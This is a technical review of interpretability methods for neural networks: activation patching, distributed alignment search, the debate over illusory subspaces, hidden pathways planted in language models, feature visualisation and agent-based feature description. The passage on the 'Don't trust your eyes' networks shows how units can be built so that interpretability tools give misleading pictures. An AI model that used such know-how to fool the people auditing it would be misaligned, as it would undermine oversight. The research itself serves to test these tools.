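An *interchange intervention* is a patch paired with a prediction of the model's output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) describes training GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. One hypothesis is that the model adds the first two numbers, stores the result and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher could run the model on 2 + 3 + 4 but replace the stored result with the one from 5 + 1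 + 7. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 6 + 4 = 10. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that match the model's output.

The researcher also has to know where the model stores the result, which may not be in any particular set of neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns a subspace to swap. If $R$ is a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one, the new activation is

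$$\hat h = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This replaces the base activation's coordinates along those $k$ directions with the source's and leaves everything else unchanged. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to make the model's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Researchers usually restrict DAS to linear maps, since an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

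In the addition model, Pîslar and colleagues could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4. By layer 11, only the complete sum remained. Between those layers, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but the sum of the first two numbers fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. They conclude that these middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs.

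The hypothesis that a single variable contains the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer. Under this hypothesis, swapping that variable should always produce the source's answer. Any subspace large enough to carry everything the output depends on will pass this test, so the perfect score doesn't show how the model adds.

### A probe that passed the test

The best-known case in which an intervention confirmed a probe involves the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves, without ever showing it the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network whose training games left out one of the four possible opening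 moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent for linear probes on an untrained network. For probes with one hidden layer, the error rate fell to 1.7 percent at the trained network's seventh layer, compared with 26 percent on the untrained network.

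To test whether a network that predicts Othello moves used the board state a probe had decoded from its activations, researchers picked a square and adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They had to repeat the edit at every later layer, because those layers also used the unedited activations from earlier moves and partly restored the old board. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This is stronger evidence than a shift towards a vague property such as "positive sentiment", because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves become legal or illegal.

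The experiment established that the network used the board state, but not how the network encoded it. The intervention succeeded even though its probe made the encoding look more complicated than it was. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works well if its labels are "current player's disc" and "opponent's disc" instead of "black" and "white". A black disc belongs to the current player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to reverse its direction every move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that changing activations along the new probe's directions also changed the network's moves.

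### How a patch can succeed for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe a more serious problem. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero.

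Now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the right answer without changing the unit that carries the signal. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit, and patching along the diagonal splits this difference equally between the first two units. The second unit, which is zero on every natural input, then raises the output by 4. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

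They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go shopping together, and the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads (the components that move information between positions) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to avoid that name and copy the other one. Patching in the signal from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should therefore make the model favor "John" over "Mary".

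Layer 8 also has an MLP, which processes each position separately and which earlier research had found contributes little to this task. It has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream. The table gives the share of Mary's lead over John that each patch removed. At 100 percent, the two names are level on average.

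| What they patched | Share of lead removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, entire hidden activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, entire activation at the last word | 123.6% | 54.8% |

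Patching the whole MLP slightly increased Mary's lead, but if the MLP carried the signal, this should have worked at least as well as patching one direction. Most of the single direction's effect also depended on a part of the activation that doesn't reach the rest of the network. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP's input contains the signal, so some direction in its hidden activation will vary with the signal, and another can write the signal to the MLP's output. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

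### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as an ordinary feature of distributed representations.

They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the third unit's direction even though that unit is the only one that carries the input to the output.

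However, this depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives 5, the full effect. (Wu and colleagues mistakenly say that rescaling would strengthen their case.) Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction and every remainder points along it. So we can't use the three-unit network to judge whether the test works.

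Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP direction flipped only 4 percent of answers, in a model that gets more than 90 percent of these sentences right. When they repeated the search, they also got 4 percent for the MLP, compared with 70 percent for the residual stream. They interpret the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can halve one answer's lead over the other without changing which answer the model gives. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the lead in log-odds halves but the answer is still "Mary".

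Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this. The average lead in their experiment was a substantial 3.5 logits. Several components often share a signal, so three such patches together would change the answer. They also found similar directions for factual recall, which could make GPT2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues reasonably object that a direction learned from one example may work only for that example.

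Judging the MLP direction by how many answers it flipped would not have misled anyone here. But the result with random weights is hard to reconcile with the view that these directions are discoveries about the network, since random weights haven't learned anything. The two groups mainly disagree about how often a convincing patch works this way, and neither had measured that.

### Harmless and harmful departures

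Grant and colleagues generalised the problem from dormant directions to any patched state outside the natural distribution. They call a departure from that distribution harmless if it doesn't change the output of later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether a departure is harmless can depend on the researcher's claim. A change may affect the steps inside a block of layers without affecting the block's output. It is then harmless to a claim about the output but not to a claim about the steps.

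They show how an ordinary mean difference can activate a hidden pathway. Their network has a four-dimensional activation and three hidden units,

$$u_1 = \mathrm{relu}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{relu}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{relu}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

and it answers "A" if their sum is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the mean difference is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

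| Activation | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| Natural A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| Natural B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| Natural B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| First B plus mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| Second B plus mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

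Adding the mean difference appears to succeed completely, since both B activations now give "A", but in the first case the answer comes entirely from $u_3$, which is zero on every natural input. In an extended version of this network, the same patched activation gives "A" in some contexts and a third answer, "C", in others where no natural activation gives "C". An experimenter who tested only the contexts that give "A" would miss this.

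To find out how common such departures are, Grant and colleagues examined mean-difference patching and SAE reconstructions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a version of DAS in another Llama model. They measured the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations, which is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a natural comparison set was. The distance includes harmless departures, so this result doesn't mean that the methods gave wrong answers.

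Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training of DAS. Suppose a swap should produce an activation in which one variable equals 3 and another equals 5. The penalty is based on how far the swapped activation is from the average natural activation for inputs where the variables have those values. In the Llama experiment, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial network, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99 percent. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes that were not used to train DAS.

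Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. They also had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Planting the wrong mechanism

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made it possible to check this by adding hidden pathways to real language models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" in one task, and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that" in the other.

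Each planted unit measures how far a later layer's input extends in some direction and switches on only above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold slightly above the highest value that any of their prompts produced, so the unit stayed off and the model's answers to those prompts didn't change. If an intervention pushed the value past the threshold, the unit could change the answer.

They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions. In the first, the units affected the output directly. In the second, they added to the activity of one existing neuron, and in the third, they spread their effect over 64 existing neurons. In the fourth, the units spread their effect over 128 neurons, each kept within its natural range by a cap, so only the combination of values was unnatural.

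The researchers could tell which interventions depended on the planted units by switching those units off. If the model's answer flipped back when the units were off, they counted the successful intervention as having used the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen first tested whether distance from natural activations identifies interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. For each successful intervention, they measured how far the altered activation was from its nearest natural neighbour and from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. On the pronoun task, both measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, where 0.5 is chance. Successes through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than genuine successes. On the other task, neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation was often enough to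 trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often took a larger one.

### Testing what happens downstream

Their alternative looks at the layers after the intervention. For each answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to that answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding each of these neurons within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears:

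$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}.$$

If an intervention gives a logit difference of 4, and holding the neurons in range reduces it to 1, the drop is 3. When the typical natural difference is also 3, the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) is $(4 - 1)/3 = 1$. A departure that later layers don't respond to scores zero, because it doesn't affect the neurons.

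For the first three versions of the planted pathways, this test identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in all four models. These conditions were favourable because the test looks for neurons outside their range, and the researchers had built those pathways to push neurons outside it. For pathways that write directly to the output, holding the planted units in range means switching them off, which is nearly how the researchers defined the right answer.

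The fourth version is a harder test. The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions on the pronoun task.

| Model | 64 neurons: distance | 64 neurons: holding in range | 128 capped neurons: distance | 128 capped neurons: holding in range | 128 capped neurons: projecting first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
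| Pythia-6.9B | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

For the last column, the researchers first moved each later layer's activity to the closest point on a surface fitted to 30 similar natural examples, then held the neurons in range. This method can detect some unnatural combinations, and it worked fairly well for verb agreement in the three larger models (0.75 to 0.85). But nothing they tried worked reliably on the pronoun task in Qwen.

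The individual figures are also rather unstable. In a repeat of one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC of the holding test from 0.86 to 0.76.

### When training finds the shortcut

The researchers next trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task, with any of the first three versions, the pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. On verb agreement, where the natural signal is stronger, that share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen. Training one direction took 150 steps with 128 prompt pairs each, or 19,200 interventions. The extra queries didn't make the result more faithful, because DAS training favors whichever pathway produces the right answer most easily.

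They also prevented DAS from using the main directions of natural variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26 percent of examples, and the planted pathways caused all of those successes.

A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists. The experiment doesn't show how often such pathways exist, since the researchers chose how strong to make them. Many of the interventions were also up to four or five times stronger than an ordinary swap, which makes hidden pathways easier to trigger.

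### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then ran the downstream test on the original models. They flagged a successful intervention if holding neurons in range removed more than a typical natural preference. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in any model and task.

In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS was kept from using only the largest direction of natural variation and the usual DAS direction. It still succeeded on 24 to 33 percent of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes were flagged. The model's own signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

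Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, Liu and Chen flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns. All of these came from interventions at the last word of the prompt and involved naturally active neurons that had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call the flagged cases candidates, because no one knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

The low rate elsewhere is evidence against only one kind of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three versions, but at most 2.6 percent for the capped neurons. The test also doesn't cover attention heads or any position except the last.

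Liu and Chen's experiment doesn't settle the dispute about MLPs either, because they intervened in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already said the problem was less likely. The prediction that most MLPs contain misleading directions remains untested at this scale.

### When later layers repair the damage

Patching a component that matters can also have little effect on the model's output. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they disabled part of a language model, later parts that were normally inactive could take over, an effect known as self-repair. Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit difference, and disabling it causes a later head to add an extra 2. The measured effect is then only 1, so the researcher underestimates the first head's contribution by two thirds. GPT-2 has such backup heads for the task with Mary and John.

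A backup head is a hidden pathway, since it is inactive on natural inputs and an intervention activates it. But it makes a real cause look unimportant, which is the opposite of the error a dormant direction produces by making an irrelevant one look important. Self-repair also complicates the downstream test, because holding neurons in range may trigger compensation too, which makes the Qwen cases less certain.

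Later layers may respond similarly to unnatural activations in general. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) compares natural activations with artificial ones of the same length. The artificial ones at first grow much faster from layer to layer, then hardly at all, and then at close to the natural rate. The paper interprets this as the model moving them back towards natural regions. If so, later layers may often correct small departures. But growth rate is indirect evidence, since an activation can grow at the natural rate and still be unnatural in other ways.

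### Staying close to natural activations

Several recent methods try to avoid unnatural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" If the activations for the seven days form a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where there are no natural activations. Steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations kept the model's outputs closer to those it gives without intervention than steering along a straight line did. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to move steered activations back towards natural ones.

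These methods should help keep a steered model coherent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability under strong steering as a result of leaving the natural region, although it assumes this relationship rather than deriving it. For claims about mechanism, the methods share the weakness that Liu and Chen found in distance measures. They make the activation look natural where the researcher intervenes, but it can still trigger a hidden pathway later in the model.

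Liu and Chen therefore tried penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, the share of successes that relied mainly on the first three kinds of planted pathway fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while DAS's success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. When they also barred DAS from using the model's genuine signal, the penalty made false successes rarer but did not eliminate them, and at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways.

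## Synthesised inputs against natural examples

Patching can put a network into a state that no input produces. Constructing an input instead avoids this problem because every activation then comes from an ordinary forward pass, but the input may look nothing like the network's usual data. The most direct comparisons between synthesised and natural inputs come from image models, where researchers can optimise an image to activate any unit they choose.

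### Drawing what excites a unit

In *feature visualisation*, the researcher starts with an image of random noise, runs the network on it and computes how one unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then adjust every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. This method might separate things that nearly always occur together in photographs. For example, dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so it may be unclear from the photographs that excite a unit whether it responds to the eyes or the face. Feature visualisation should add the rest of the face only if doing so raises the activation.

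Without further constraints, the result usually looks like static, because networks respond strongly to fine patterns that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore maximise

$$a(x) - \lambda R(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on the image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for unrealistic images and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, describe the usual penalties and constraints, along with their drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step removes the static but also removes genuine edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly between steps favours patterns that don't depend on exact pixel values. Some researchers search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives realistic pictures, but nobody can then tell which parts reflect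 the network under study and which reflect the generator.

Most of these remedies make the image more natural. MACO, proposed by Fel and colleagues, treats the image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave at its average over natural photographs and lets the optimiser change only how the waves line up. Instead of maximising activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes real images relevant to the unit and adjusts the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution. For a unit in the middle of the network, the researcher therefore has to find the natural examples before synthesis can begin.

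### People predicting activations

If a visualisation explains a unit, people who see it should be better at predicting what activates that unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using the popular method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. On each trial of the main task, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, either all synthetic or all natural. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom, would also activate the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

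| Reference images | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with natural images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest image only, second experiment | 23 | 64% | 73% |

Participants who saw no reference images did little better than chance, so the synthetic images helped. But natural images helped more, and people who saw them answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people. Natural images were still more helpful for units that the researchers had hand-picked for their interpretable visualisations.

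This task favours natural images because the photographs participants judged came from the same collection as the natural references. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict how the network handles natural inputs. That is a fair reply if the goal is prediction, but a participant can predict correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If the unit responds to dog eyes, for example, all nine natural references will contain dogs, and a participant can choose correctly by picking the photograph with a dog.

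Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this shortcut fails. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The task should favour synthetic images if they isolate the feature that activates the unit. The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers and showed each person only one kind of reference image.

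Participants' accuracy was 68 percent with synthetic images, 66 to 67 percent with natural or other references, and 60 percent with none. The margins of error were three or four points, so either synthetic or natural images could have a small advantage. The task may also be too hard to reveal one. In one condition, the researchers blurred everything in the natural images except the most important patch, which directed participants to the relevant part, but this didn't help either.

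Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the activation range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another, apparently by using the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. The flaw inflates accuracy by different amounts for different networks. But it can't explain why natural images lead in the last row of the table, because those participants saw no weakly activating images.

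Newer synthetic images are probably better than the ones in these experiments. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a human study in which MACO's images helped participants significantly more than Olah and colleagues' images, which gave no significant improvement over no image. But that study didn't compare MACO with natural photographs, and Görgün and colleagues evaluate VITAL against other synthesis methods. Larger networks don't seem to make the problem easier. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that neither bigger models nor more training data made units easier for people to interpret.

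### Altered networks and misleading pictures

Even an image that people find clear may not reflect how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two have nothing to do with each other. Suppose $F$ is a unit that responds to feathers and $D$ is a unit that responds to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image at any stage of its optimisation. With a very large constant $k$, they could then build a new unit $A$ along these lines:

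$$B = \mathrm{relu}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{relu}(F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C.$$

On a photograph, $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the new unit detects feathers. On a synthetic image, $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so optimising the image produces a doughnut. The researchers used this circuit to shuffle the visualisations of InceptionV1's entire last layer. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

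Their other method needs no classifier. Optimised images excite units far more strongly than any photograph, so the researchers added units that switch on only above the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy on photographs didn't change. The added units are hidden pathways similar to those Liu and Chen planted in language models, except that they are triggered by a synthetic input rather than an intervention.

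Someone had to build these networks, so they don't show that visualisations mislead in ordinary ones. To test whether they do, Geirhos and colleagues compared the unaltered InceptionV1's activations on photographs of a class, such as cats, with its activations on the synthetic image for the same class. They scaled the similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 of two photographs from different classes. The similarity was about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

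The scores stayed low even in layers that researchers describe as detecting parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should activate in the usual way. One would expect some difference in the earliest layers, which respond to colours and textures. The test covered only Olah and colleagues' method and only units in the last layer. VITAL would probably do better, but almost by design, since it optimises images to produce natural-looking activations.

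Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no method of predicting a function's other values from its highest and lowest points can guarantee better results than always guessing the midpoint, even if one knows that the function is a neural network. For example, two units that both output 0 on a blank image and 1 on the optimised one can disagree about almost everything in between. As the blank image gradually turns into the optimised one, one unit might stay near 0 almost to the end while the other jumps to nearly 1 straight away.

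This is a worst-case result, and the experiments with people suggest that trained units are usually better behaved. It also applies to a unit's top natural examples, which are extremes too. The researchers recommend using visualisations to come up with hypotheses and not to confirm them. (Synthesis may be more useful when the target is itself an unusual input, such as the trigger of a planted trojan.)

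### Writing texts to test a description

Text consists of separate tokens, so a researcher can't adjust it as smoothly as an image to raise an activation. Work on language models has instead turned to agents that write whole texts to test a description of a feature. These texts are synthesised, but they can be ordinary sentences. *SAGE* (2025) was an early system that worked this way. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents another, with one agent that finds features (FeatureFinder) and one that explains them (FeatureExplainer).

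FeatureExplainer starts from a description that a language model wrote after reading the feature's top-activating passages. The agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the description is right, and 12 similar texts that should not. It runs all of them through the model, records the feature's activations and scores the description on seven measures, including how many standard deviations separate the two groups' activations. The agent then looks at where the description did worst, revises it and writes new texts.

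For one SAE feature in Gemma-2, the initial description missed that the active passages were in French. The revisions corrected this:

| Version | Description, shortened | Separation of the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | Knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting | 0.00 |
| Revision 1 | Colloquial French in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 2.24 |
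| Revision 2 | Informal French, particularly about technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 2.53 |
| Revision 3 | Informal French, focusing on technology and troubleshooting | −0.72 |
| Revision 4 | Informal French, focusing on technology and pragmatic usage | 1.39 |

The loop clearly found something that the initial description had missed. But the four revisions' scores range from excellent to worse than useless, even though the revisions mean almost the same thing. Each description is tested on its own small set of texts, so much of the difference between two scores can come from the texts. All four revisions also keep the reference to technology. A few French sentences about cooking would show whether that reference belongs.

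Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revision ranked above the initial description for 64 percent of 1,600 features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79 percent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weak evidence that revision helps, because a single initial description competed with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would win 80 percent of the time. If the revisions were near-copies that always scored the same as each other, a revision would win 50 percent of the time. The rate expected without any real improvement is probably between these two figures.

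Revision with GPT-4o mini was cheap, costing 0.6 cents per feature instead of 0.02 cents, though it took 13 calls to the language model instead of one.

FeatureFinder works in the other direction, from a topic to a feature. It takes groups of prompts, for example in different languages, and looks for features that are significantly more active on one group than on the rest. For Romance languages, this produced 2,453 candidates, but a language model judged only 18 of them specific and relevant. The agent also searched the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons in that model that handle quotation marks, and the agent found two of them in under two minutes.

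### Describing triggers and effects together

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, an agent that writes three descriptions of each SAE feature: what activates it, what amplifying it makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are related. To test the first description, a language model writes texts that fit it and texts that narrowly fail to. The Input score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and the share of the others that leave it inactive. The Output score is based on how much of the rise in token logits the second description covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that became less likely.

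| Method | Features tested | Input score | Output score | Tokens used per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | – | 0.80 million |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 27.8% | 0.005 million |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 84.0% | 35.0% | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 0.76 million |

Token Change, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, amplifies a feature on random prompts. It makes a single attempt, whereas DAFI revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds and reports the scores of the best version. Part of DAFI's lead therefore comes from picking the luckiest round. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, is a fairer comparison because it could also check its scores and revise. Without a budget limit, it did slightly better than DAFI on inputs and worse on outputs, and used about 18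 times as many tokens.

The Input score also rewards narrow descriptions. It tests whether texts that fit the description activate the feature, but not whether the description covers everything that activates it. One feature's known examples from ordinary text mostly contained the English word "the". DAFI found that the feature also responds to words for "in the" in Italian, French, Arabic and other languages. Its narrowest description, which mentioned only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", scored 100 percent.

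Liu and colleagues then compared triggers with effects for 215 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. For 70.7 percent, the trigger and effect differed in meaning. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", with no apparent connection. The exact percentage is uncertain because two researchers who categorised a sample of features by hand agreed only 70 percent of the time. Still, the result fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that descriptions based on inputs often differ from those based on promoted tokens.

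### Agents as experimenters

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose their own experiments. Each of ten agents received a concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and had to find which of the 131,072 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B best represents it. The agents could write any texts and see which features were active on them. The researchers then scored each chosen feature on texts the agents had never seen and compared it with a feature that experts had selected.

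| Measure | Best agent's score | Expert feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |
| Separating the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Activation rank among all features | 75.4 | 100 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The best result in each row may come from a different agent. The agents nearly matched the experts on separation. The large gap in steering is weaker evidence about their skill, because the agents could only measure activations and could not test steering before submitting an answer. Some of the expert features also came from a public list of features known to steer well.

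The ranking measure also unfairly penalises features with weaker activations. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol found one such feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice, but it scored only 4 out of 100 on rank.

In the agents' records, Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature that represents cats and found one with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. These counterexamples showed that the feature was detecting the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

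A counterexample is useful only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. In the Portuguese task, the same agent wrote a sentence about going to the bakery, translated it into English, and then submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms even though that feature's activation was 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms.

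Doing more experiments didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 had the best overall score and wrote an average of 39 texts per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 and came seventh. After testing some candidates, agents went back to look for new ones in 13 to 88 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. Across the ten agents, this rate had almost no correlation with the overall score (a rank correlation of about −0.05). The agents differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that going back is useless.

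### Counterexamples or unnatural inputs?

An agent that writes its own texts has two advantages over someone who reads a feature's top passages. It can look for cases where its description of the feature fails, and it can use texts that don't occur in natural data. One would have to vary these separately to find out which matters.

Liu and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They ran DAFI on the same 100 features with two kinds of starting evidence. One was passages from ordinary text that activate the feature. The other came from running the model on nearly all of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, each on its own after the marker that opens every text.

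| Starting evidence | Input score before revision | Input score after revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages from ordinary text | 82.1% | 91.4% |
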